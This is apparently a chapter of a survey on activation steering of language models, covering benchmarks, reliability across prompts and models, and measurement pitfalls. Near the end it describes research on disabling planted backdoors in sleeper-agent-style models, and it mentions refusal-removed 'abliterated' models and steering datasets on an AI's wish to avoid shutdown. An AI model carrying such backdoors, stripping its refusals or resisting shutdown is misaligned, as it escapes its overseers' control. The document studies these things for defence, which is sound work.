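*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReFT-r1, a method that also trains the direction to detect the concept. At each position, it computes a detection score $\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$, the dot product of the activation $h_i$ and the direction $w$ with negative values set to zero. During training, it adds $w$, scaled by the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text, to every activation. A penalty pushes the other scores towards zero. After training, steering is ordinary activation addition with $w$.

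Low-rank representation fine-tuning, or LoReFT, trains an edit that depends on the activation. Wu and other researchers introduced it in 2024. Its formula is

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. The product $Rh$ gives the activation's current position along each direction, and $Wh + b$ gives the new position. The edit moves the activation there without changing it in any other direction. With a single direction and $W = 0$, the activation's position along it is always set to $b$, much as in clamping. LoReFT trains new parameters while leaving the original weights unchanged, and Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning methods.

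### Linear AcT

These methods produce a direction, but the developer usually still has to search for a good strength. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tried to remove that search. They first observe that a mean shift moves the activations' average but not their spread, which can differ between toxic and harmless text.

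Suppose one number in the activations takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on toxic texts and 4, 6 and 8 on harmless ones. The means differ by 4, so a mean shift gives 5, 6 and 7, which has the right average but too narrow a range. Linear AcT also rescales the values, using a map $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$. The toxic and harmless texts don't come in pairs, so the program sorts both lists and matches the smallest value with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. It then fits the map by least squares:

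$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a^{(i)} - m_a)(b^{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a^{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are the sorted values and $m_a$ and $m_b$ their means. In the example, $\omega$ and $\beta$ are both 2, and the map turns 1, 2 and 3 into exactly 4, 6 and 8. The program then applies

$$(1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

with a strength $\lambda$ between 0, which changes nothing, and 1, which applies the full map. Many earlier steering methods are the special case $\omega = 1$, but their strength has no natural upper limit.

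Each number in the activations gets its own map. Like Zou and colleagues' method, the program works layer by layer, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place. When removing an attribute, it leaves values outside the range of the training data unchanged. A developer can merge the finished maps into the model's linear layers, so the maps add no computation at inference time.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% in Llama 3 8B. A plain mean shift, fitted layer by layer in the same way, worked equally well (0.54% and 1.38%), so the rescaling made no difference here. Activation Addition, whose vector comes from a single pair of prompts, hardly helped (3.96% and 5.57%). The measured improvement for Gemma was smaller when a Llama model rated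 the continuations in place of the toxicity classifier. The toxic share then fell from 13.4% to 4.1%, about a threefold reduction instead of a sevenfold one.

Rescaling mattered more for adding concepts. Linear AcT produced the concept most often at a strength of about 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. The mean shift peaked at a strength of about 2.5, and Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention needed about 5 to reach a similar result at similar perplexity. In this test, Linear AcT's advantage over Inference-Time Intervention was mainly that it worked at its default strength.

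### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the same tasks. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each. For each of the four layers, they drew 500 concepts from the automatic labels of published autoencoder features. Methods that need training data received 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The steered model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, in up to 128 tokens, at each of 14 strengths. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the strength and the other half to test it.

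A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporated the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't make up for garbled text by mentioning the concept often. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt that asked for the concept, and this prompt went before the instruction.

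| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Principal component of differences | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Probe weights | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.04 | 0.02 |

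LoRA trains small matrices and adds them to the model's own weight matrices. Prompting and LoReFT tied on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting's score rose by half while most other methods' scores did not change. Prompting beat the autoencoder features on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and the difference of means beat them on 58.7%.

The supervised steering vector came last, although it was trained by gradient descent on the same responses as LoReFT and ReFT-r1. This may be because training added the vector unscaled, fixing its length as well as its direction, while the test multiplied it by a range of strengths.

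The benchmark also confirmed that a direction can detect a concept well and still steer badly. Wu and colleagues measured detection by how often a method gives a text with the concept a higher score than a text without it. The probe did this 94% of the time and the labeled autoencoder features 70%. When the researchers chose each feature by how well it detected the concept in the training examples, rather than by its label, detection rose to 92% but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

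Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the result was unfair to autoencoders because the features had poor labels. They relabeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They also removed features with little measurable effect on the output and chose the strength separately for each remaining feature. On several of the sites, features selected this way scored about as high on Gemma 2 9B as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

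This shows that labels matter, but not that autoencoders match fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original study, which used different and often more obscure concepts. They did rerun prompting, which also scored higher with the simpler labels and stayed ahead of steering, so LoRA might have improved too. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is correct.

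### Adding a concept and removing one

AxBench tested only instruction-tuned models, and only whether a method could add a concept. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to base models and to removing toxicity. It used base and instruction-tuned versions of four models: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The 60 concepts were everyday ones such as carrots, golf and the heart. For each method and concept, every model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from general prompts such as "Tell a story".

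The researchers compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods (Inference-Time Intervention, Contrastive Activation Addition and Linear AcT). A 32-billion-parameter model rated success, fluency and instruction following separately. The researchers also rated about 1,200 of the continuations. Their ratings agreed well with the model's on concepts and fluency, but less well on instruction following.

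Steering could add a concept to the base models' output, but whenever it did so effectively, fluency and instruction following dropped sharply. Much of the damage was repetition. When Linear AcT was used to add the concept "carrot", SmolLM3 kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Of the steering methods, Contrastive Activation Addition had the best balance between success and fluency, but prompting and fine-tuning produced more relevant and more fluent text than any of them. For example, when asked for a myth, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model began a story about a lone carrot that thrives through a long, dark night.

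The instruction-tuned models barely responded to steering. Most of their continuations were indistinguishable from those of the unsteered model. They were fluent and followed the prompt but did not express the concept. Steering was also less effective on larger Qwen models.

The ranking was reversed for toxicity. Macocco and colleagues used prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke toxic text, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Even the instruction-tuned models became at least slightly less toxic. This is an important exception to the AxBench ranking, but the prompting baseline consisted of ten simple requests, such as to continue the text politely. The fluency ratings also come from the concept test, not the toxicity test. A steered model that answered a hostile prompt by repeating a harmless phrase would have counted as a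 success, so it is unclear how much fluency was lost in reducing toxicity.

### Instruction-tuned models that respond to steering

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, had better results with instruction-tuned models. They steered Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B to follow instructions about format, length and the use of particular words. To make a vector, they ran a set of requests with and without an instruction such as "Format the output as JSON", recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences. They scaled the average to length 1 to get a direction $u$.

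For format instructions, the program computes the strength anew at each position:

$$x' = x + (\bar{z} - x \cdot u)\,u$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average position along $u$ when the prompt contains the instruction. Steering always moves the activation to that average, so it changes the activation little or not at all when the model is already writing JSON. Stolfo and colleagues chose a layer for each instruction using separate test requests and a check on perplexity. If no layer improved the results, they didn't steer for that instruction.

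When the prompt didn't mention the format, the models produced it about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% with steering. When the prompt did mention it, they complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering notably improved compliance in two of the four models. Asking for the format was therefore much more effective than steering alone, but steering could reinforce the request.

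Length was easier to control. Phi-3's plot for a film about dreams and superpowers shrank from 324 words to 228, 203, 81 and 23 as the steering strength rose from 0 to 40. Steering also made the model more likely to stay within limits of one to five sentences stated in the prompt.

A vector made from prompts such as "ensure the word does not appear" raised the logit of the forbidden word, presumably because the instruction mentions it. To exclude a word, Stolfo and colleagues therefore made a vector for including it and subtracted that vector. In one example, a model asked to avoid "step" wrote a guide that used "steps". With the subtraction, it wrote a similar guide without the word.

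GPT-4o wrote five yes-or-no questions about each request and used them to judge the quality of the answers. Steering usually lowered the score about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did, although a few answers contained nonsense or repetition.

No study has directly tested why these vectors worked when those of Macocco and colleagues barely did. One difference is that Stolfo and colleagues extracted their vectors from the model's response to an instruction, while Macocco and colleagues used sentences that merely mentioned a concept. Another is that Stolfo and colleagues searched for a suitable layer for each instruction, whereas Macocco and colleagues steered the same type of layer throughout the model. Macocco and colleagues did tune the settings for fine-tuning, and they recommend that developers also tune those for Inference-Time Intervention and Linear AcT.

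The aims also differ in whether they conflict with the user's request. A model can describe a sound in JSON and still do what the user asked, but mentioning carrots in the description works against the request, and instruction tuning trains models to stay on the subject. A better direction or a more flexible edit can overcome some of this resistance, since ReFT-r1 and LoReFT got instruction-tuned Gemma models to include unrelated concepts in their answers in AxBench.

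### Steering summaries, and combining steering with prompts

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a practical task, summarizing chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and reading difficulty of the summaries in all 13 models. It did not make the summaries toxic until the strength exceeded about 2, when the text became strings of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training, which fits the idea that steering works less well when it opposes what a model has learned to do.

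Strong steering led the models first to invent facts and then to repeat themselves. For example, one news article reported criticism of Finnair for flying over Ukraine. When Llama 1B summarized it with the positive-sentiment vector at a strength of 1.5, the summary began by saying that the airline "was praised" for its efforts to reassure passengers. Such an error is harder to notice than repetition because the sentence is fluent. Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than reading-difficulty vectors, which change style more than content.

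Braun and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. The table shows the ratings for steering towards simpler language and the share of two-word sequences that were distinct.

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Distinct two-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
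| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Prompting hardly affected quality but offered less control than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 by default and 0.27 with a request for a positive summary. Steering raised the average to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective.

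Steering and prompting worked best together. In Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment to roughly 0.5, while steering with a matching prompt needed a strength of only 0.5, which does much less damage. Braun and colleagues also tried switching the vector off at any token where the activation was already further along the vector's direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control.

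Larger models in this study were more resistant to damage and easier to steer, whereas Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can make a summary more cheerful and still summarize the text, but neither study isolates the effect of size.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, found steering even more competitive. They steered 14 models towards or away from five personality traits and scored the answers to open questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a dog. Difference-of-means vectors beat an established method of personality prompting in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two methods gave the best results in 13 models.

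An earlier study with largely the same kind of vectors had reported that prompting worked better. Blas and colleagues attribute the different result to their wider search for the right steering strength. They measured strength in units of half the distance between the average activations for a trait and its opposite, which makes the scale comparable across layers. They then raised the strength until a classifier judged the text no longer fluent. This search may also have favoured steering, because they ranked each method by its best score.

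*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses steering to represent a range of human values in answers to health questions. One model writes several drafts, each steered towards a different value, and a second model combines them. The answers covered more of the relevant values than answers based on persona prompts when five of the seven models tested did the combining, for example 30.7% against 25.4% with LLaMA3-8B. Persona prompts did better with the two Qwen models. The system also selects the relevant values automatically, so the gains aren't necessarily due to steering.

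### Why perplexity can mislead

Macocco and colleagues tested each of the eight model versions with five methods and with none, which gave them fluency ratings for 48 conditions. They used these ratings to check how well measures that are easier to obtain track fluency. For each measure they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts the conditions in the same order as the ratings, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. The correlation was 0 for perplexity, computed with a separate 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.81 for the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

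In one of their examples, a text that kept repeating "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. An ordinary statement that carrots are a source of beta-carotene had a perplexity of 5.2. "What is the sound of the carrot?" is grammatical but scored 50.3, because it is short and puts the word in an unusual context. Text from fine-tuned models also often had high perplexity, because it was vivid and used uncommon words. Repetitive text can therefore score as low as fluent text, and original text can score as high as broken text.

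The type-token ratio detects the repetition directly. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Writing the sentence twice lowers the ratio to 0.3, and ten times to 0.06. In Braun and colleagues' data, a similar measure, the average share of distinct two-word runs, has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the average fluency rating across all 11 strengths they tested, from −5 to 5.

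These measures work well because steered text currently fails mainly by repeating itself. As with distinct n-grams, random words would score very well, and longer texts have lower type-token ratios than short ones even when well written. Macocco and colleagues doubt the ratio would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage. The zero correlation for perplexity comes from averages over very different methods and models, so perplexity could still be informative when a developer varies the strength of a single method that doesn't cause repetition.

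For the earlier methods, a small rise in the perplexity of generated text is therefore weak evidence of fluency, and a ranking by perplexity alone is unreliable. There were already signs of this in the PPLM experiments, where human ratings of fluency fell sharply while perplexity improved slightly. The comparison of DExperts with GeDi is more reliable because Liu and colleagues also measured repetition and collected human ratings. Turner and colleagues' figures for Activation Addition are harder to interpret. Perplexity more than doubled in several of their sentiment tests, which shows that the text became less predictable but not whether it became worse.

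The criticism doesn't apply in the same way when researchers measure the controlled model's perplexity on human-written text. But that test can miss repetition, because the model predicts each word from the human text and never from its own output. Rodríguez and colleagues reported both kinds of perplexity for detoxification, and neither rose by more than 1.4 points with Linear AcT. When they added concepts at full strength, the generated text had a perplexity of 8.5, which they considered acceptable. Fluent sentences about a concept could produce that figure, but so could a mixture of unusual sentences and the kind of repetition that Macocco and colleagues later found with the same method.

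## How reliably steering works across prompts, concepts and models, 2024 to 2026

The first steering papers mostly reported averages, for a few models and at the strength that worked best. A vector with a good average can still fail on particular inputs, when the prompt is reworded, or in another model. It can also behave differently when a developer changes its strength or adds a second vector. From 2024, researchers tested these cases one by one, and two studies from late 2026 examined whether tests measure the effect a developer wants.

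### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 sets of two-choice questions, on subjects such as religion, personality and an AI system's wish to avoid being shut down. The models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer:

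$$m = u_{+} - u_{-}$$

They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the question's steerability. At a slope of 1, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour by about 2.7. Tan and colleagues call a question anti-steerable if its slope is negative, which means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

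For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning they had negative slopes. The slopes for accepting correction clustered around a high median, while those for preferring immediate rewards formed two separate groups. The average increases that Panickssery and colleagues had reported for both behaviours hid this difference.

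Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Models were generally easier to steer towards a behaviour when the matching answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". They were also easier to steer towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the data for each vector to cancel out differences between them. This keeps the letter out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector differently depending on the letter. Suppose the slope is 1.5 when B is the matching answer and −0.5 when A is. The average is 0.5, but half of the answers move the wrong way. Correcting for the model's general preference for one letter doesn't help, because it changes $m$ by the same amount at every strength and so doesn't change the slope.

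These format effects explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and found the same layer for almost all, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak response. The models may not represent these behaviours as single directions, or they may split what people regard as one behaviour into several.

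The example pairs behind a vector give some warning of trouble. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two statistical predictors of success. One is how clearly the positive and negative activations separate into two clusters. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine between the difference for each pair and the final vector $s$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-,\; s\big)$$

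If the differences for two pairs are (2, 0) and (4, 0), their average is (3, 0) and the agreement is 1, the maximum. Differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same average, but the agreement is only 0.6 because their second components cancel out in the average. Both predictors take little compute and correlate significantly with success, but neither identifies the inputs that a vector will move the wrong way. A developer has to count those inputs separately for each answer format.

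### New instructions and new wordings

Developers usually make a vector with one set of prompts and use it with others. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans", to the user's message or the system prompt. Some tests used contradictory instructions. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so a small test on familiar prompts is a useful first filter. On average, though, the vectors were weaker on the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

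A steering vector carried over somewhat better from one prompt to another when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both. The correlation was weak, but it is inconvenient for developers, who often want to steer a model toward behaviour it doesn't normally show.

The linear representation hypothesis claims that a direction keeps its meaning everywhere. The imperfect transfer also suggests that this is only approximately true for some of these behaviours. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so if a vector works only on prompts like those it came from, the model may be linear only in that region.

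Rewording a request without changing what it asks for seems to harm steering less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. To make one for antonyms, Nadaf recorded a model's activations after 15 correct examples and after 15 incorrect ones, then took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model supply an antonym.

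The study covered 12 short tasks and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf made a vector from each wording and tried it on the other seven, which gave 56 combinations per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models. The table shows accuracy for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

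| Task | No vector | Vector from the same wording | Vector from another wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capital cities | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most of the vectors lost little accuracy when they came from a different wording of the prompt, but the exceptions look worse when compared with using no vector. In translation, switching to a vector from another wording lowered accuracy by 17.6 points. The model was right 56% of the time without a vector, so the switch removed nearly two thirds of the vector's benefit.

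Most vectors that transferred poorly to other wordings also worked poorly on their own. For antonyms, seven of the wordings produced vectors that were 60% to 92% accurate on their own prompts, but the vector from "X has the opposite meaning of" was only 10% accurate. Across models, a vector's accuracy on its own wording correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on other wordings. Whether the two wordings were similar in style, such as both being questions, made no measurable difference to transfer.

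The cosine between the vectors from two wordings barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most an additional 1.1% of the variation after Nadaf accounted for the task. This doesn't contradict the finding about directional agreement, which compares a vector with the individual examples behind it rather than with another vector.

Nadaf also computed which tokens each vector would make more likely if the program added it just before the output. Even for vectors with an accuracy above 90%, these were mostly meaningless fragments such as "aday" and "oman". A fixed bonus for those tokens would produce gibberish, so the vectors' effect must come from the way later layers process them. A developer therefore can't judge such a vector by the tokens it points to.

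These accuracies are optimistic because Nadaf reported the best result over all layers and strengths. The answers were also very short, and none of the wordings was designed to evade the vector.

### Other models

Chuang and colleagues developed DoLa mainly on the first LLaMA models. The method subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. They searched for good settings for each model and scored it on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy when only one option is correct.

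| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% |

Accuracy didn't change in the other three models. On a second test, in which a model picks the true ending of a news passage, only LLaMA 7B clearly improved, from 58% to 63%.

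Even the original result was partly due to a scoring error. DoLa's scores are differences between log-probabilities, but Chuang and colleagues summed them over each answer as though they were log-probabilities, which can favour an answer for its length. On a measure of how much probability goes to correct answers, LLaMA 7B had appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64, but it reached 0.52 when the scores were properly converted.

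DoLa assumes that a correct answer gains probability gradually in the upper layers while a wrong one doesn't. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues plotted the probabilities of both answers across the layers and found that they stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. If the earlier layer gives two answers the same tiny probability, DoLa subtracts the same amount from both and their ranking doesn't change. The test left out written answers, on which Chuang and colleagues had also reported large gains, because the model that had graded them was no longer available.

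Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues also tested function vectors and task vectors, both meant to replace the examples in a prompt, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' original recipe, which adds up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. Task vectors, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023, are simpler. A task vector is the activation recorded at one layer after a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation at that layer for a prompt with no examples.

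The table compares each vector's accuracy on 11 word tasks with the accuracy of the same model given five examples. It shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
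| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

So even with the best settings, function vectors came close to matching the examples in only about half the cases. The right settings also differed between models. In GPT-J, the main model in the original study, ten attention heads had been enough. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Training the base models further made function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained which models would respond.

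Tan and colleagues had concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, because their 40 datasets ranked similarly in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Both findings can be true, since the same concepts may be difficult to steer in most models while the layer, strength and number of heads that a method needs still vary between models. The rankings can also be similar even if the effects differ in size.

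Some apparent differences in steering between models come from how well each model can do the task. In Nadaf's study, vectors for naming a thing's category, such as "animal" for "dog", were 90% accurate in Gemma and 9% in Llama. But Llama also scored only 9% when given examples in the prompt, so it had little ability for the vector to bring out. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues compared each model with its own performance when given examples, which separates this kind of failure from a failure of steering.

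### Changing the strength and adding vectors

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a November 2026 note by Hewitt, offers a counterexample to each of two predictions that follow if concepts are directions. The first is that a larger multiple of a direction should mean more of its concept, and the second is that the sum of two directions should express both concepts.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector $v$ that steers a language model for four tasks, one of which is to write with negative sentiment. The strength determines the task, so adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers for the first task alone, $\alpha_2 v$ for the second alone, and so on. In the second experiment, two vectors each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either.

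Hewitt takes this pattern as evidence that models process directions in a highly non-linear way, but simple addition could also produce it. Suppose a model shows whichever of three behaviours has the highest score, and two vectors change the scores as follows.

| Behaviour | First vector | Second vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad tone | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Formal style | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Writing in French | +2 | +2 | +4 |

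One vector makes the text sad and another makes it formal, but adding them makes it French. Each vector also pushed the text towards French, but less strongly than towards sadness or formality. Changing the strength of a single vector can also change which behaviour dominates. If a vector raises one behaviour's score by 1 per unit of strength and another's by 2, and the second starts 3 points behind, the first behaviour scores higher until the strength reaches 3, and the second scores higher after that.

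This is one way to understand the objection Hewitt expects, that the trained vectors are unnatural. They may be mixtures that gradient descent built for the purpose, and we can learn little from a mixture about how the model represents a single concept. A difference of means or an autoencoder feature might be closer to a real concept.

Hewitt disagrees and sees no reason to consider an average of activations more natural than a vector found by gradient descent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an average is an odd object too. Hewitt also says that trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, but the evidence depends on the training method. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 beat the difference of means by a wide margin, while the plain supervised vector came last. Hewitt invites critics to define naturalness formally in a way that rules out the counterexamples, and accepts that such a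 definition may exist.

Hewitt's reply is persuasive for developers. Without a test that tells a pure direction from a mixture, they can't assume that an ordinary vector is pure, and a vector that works at a strength of 1 may do something else at 3. The experiments are weaker evidence about how models represent concepts. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, which proves that such vectors exist but not that ordinary ones are often like this. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. Either way, developers need to test the exact strength and combination of vectors that a product will use.

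### What a model reports and what it does

Many tests of steering ask a model what it would do. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared such reports with behaviour. They steered four models with seven or eight billion parameters and gave them two personality questionnaires, one of which asks directly about risky activities. Separately, the models played two games from psychology, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how many times to pump up a balloon. Each further step can bring a larger reward or a loss.

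To distinguish real effects from the disturbance that any added vector causes, the researchers also steered each model with eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. With only eight random directions to compare, chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time or less.

The researchers made steering vectors in nine ways. Some came from descriptions of risk-loving people or from broad personality profiles, some from the model's own choices in the games, and some from instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test had a real effect.

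| Source of the vector | Behaviour in the games | Answers to questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | typical effect no larger than chance |
| Instructions for a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Making a model describe itself as a risk-taker therefore didn't make it take risks. The vectors derived from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game, so they didn't capture a general preference for risk.

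Instructions seemed to affect both. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also tells the model to choose a large number, whether or not that is risky. Kocielnik and colleagues made 12 directions for such shortcuts, including a preference for large quantities, and removed them from the vectors by projection. The vectors from the model's own choices then kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. Those from instructions kept 32%, and their effect was no longer distinguishable from chance at any strength.

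The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers. Adding one of each moved answers and behaviour in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the sign of the questionnaire vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while playing more recklessly. Unlike in Hewitt's experiment, the sum of two vectors usually had the effects expected from its parts.

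The study covers one trait and measures behaviour only through single decisions in simple games. Still, it weakens any claim about behaviour that relies on a model's description of itself. Blas and colleagues, for example, scored personality steering by what models wrote they would do in imagined situations. Their results show that steering changes those answers, but showing that it changes behaviour requires a task in which the model has to act.

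### Random directions and written answers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has learned to show only when a certain trigger appears in its input. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off planted backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They did so because users of edited models have no easy way to tell whether the person who changed the weights also added a backdoor. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction responsible for refusals. Most of these models come from individuals.

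Harabor and colleagues built their main steering direction from the six questions in earlier work by Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which had used probes to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Steering along this probe direction did no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor throughout a family of models without breaking them.

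Here too, a direction that is useful for detection doesn't give control. Anthropic had also warned that the signal might be so clear partly because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors, so the direction may not have the same meaning in other models. A direction made from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a hidden backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

Without the random vectors, the test could have looked like a partial success, because adding any large enough vector disrupts a model and may stop it from carrying out its backdoor. The same could happen in a test of toxicity or refusal. A fair comparison needs random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and positions.

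Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model only has to rank a few options in a multiple-choice test, and it can still do so after its predictions have become noticeably worse. When it writes an answer, it has to continue from its own tokens, so one bad choice can lead to another. Panickssery and colleagues claimed that steering has little effect on general ability, but they based this on two-option questions, which don't show how well the steered models could write.

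Measurements of steering's success have the same weakness. In 2024, Pres and colleagues built an evaluation that compared behaviours on a common scale and included meaningful baselines. They found that contrastive activation addition was less effective for several behaviours than earlier work had reported. A developer steering a chatbot therefore needs to score complete answers for both the intended behaviour and quality, using the same steering strength for both and prompts that were not used to choose the settings.

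## What inference-time control leaves unchanged in the model

Blocklists, guides and steering vectors leave the model's own policy unchanged, but users sample from the model and the control program combined. This combination also assigns a probability to every possible output for each input, so it is a new policy. If a guide raises the share of positive reviews from 46% to 90%, it doesn't matter to readers that the weights stayed fixed.

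Anyone who runs the model without the control program gets the behavior of the unchanged weights. Those weights may also limit what the program can achieve. How much this matters depends on what retraining would have changed.

### The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

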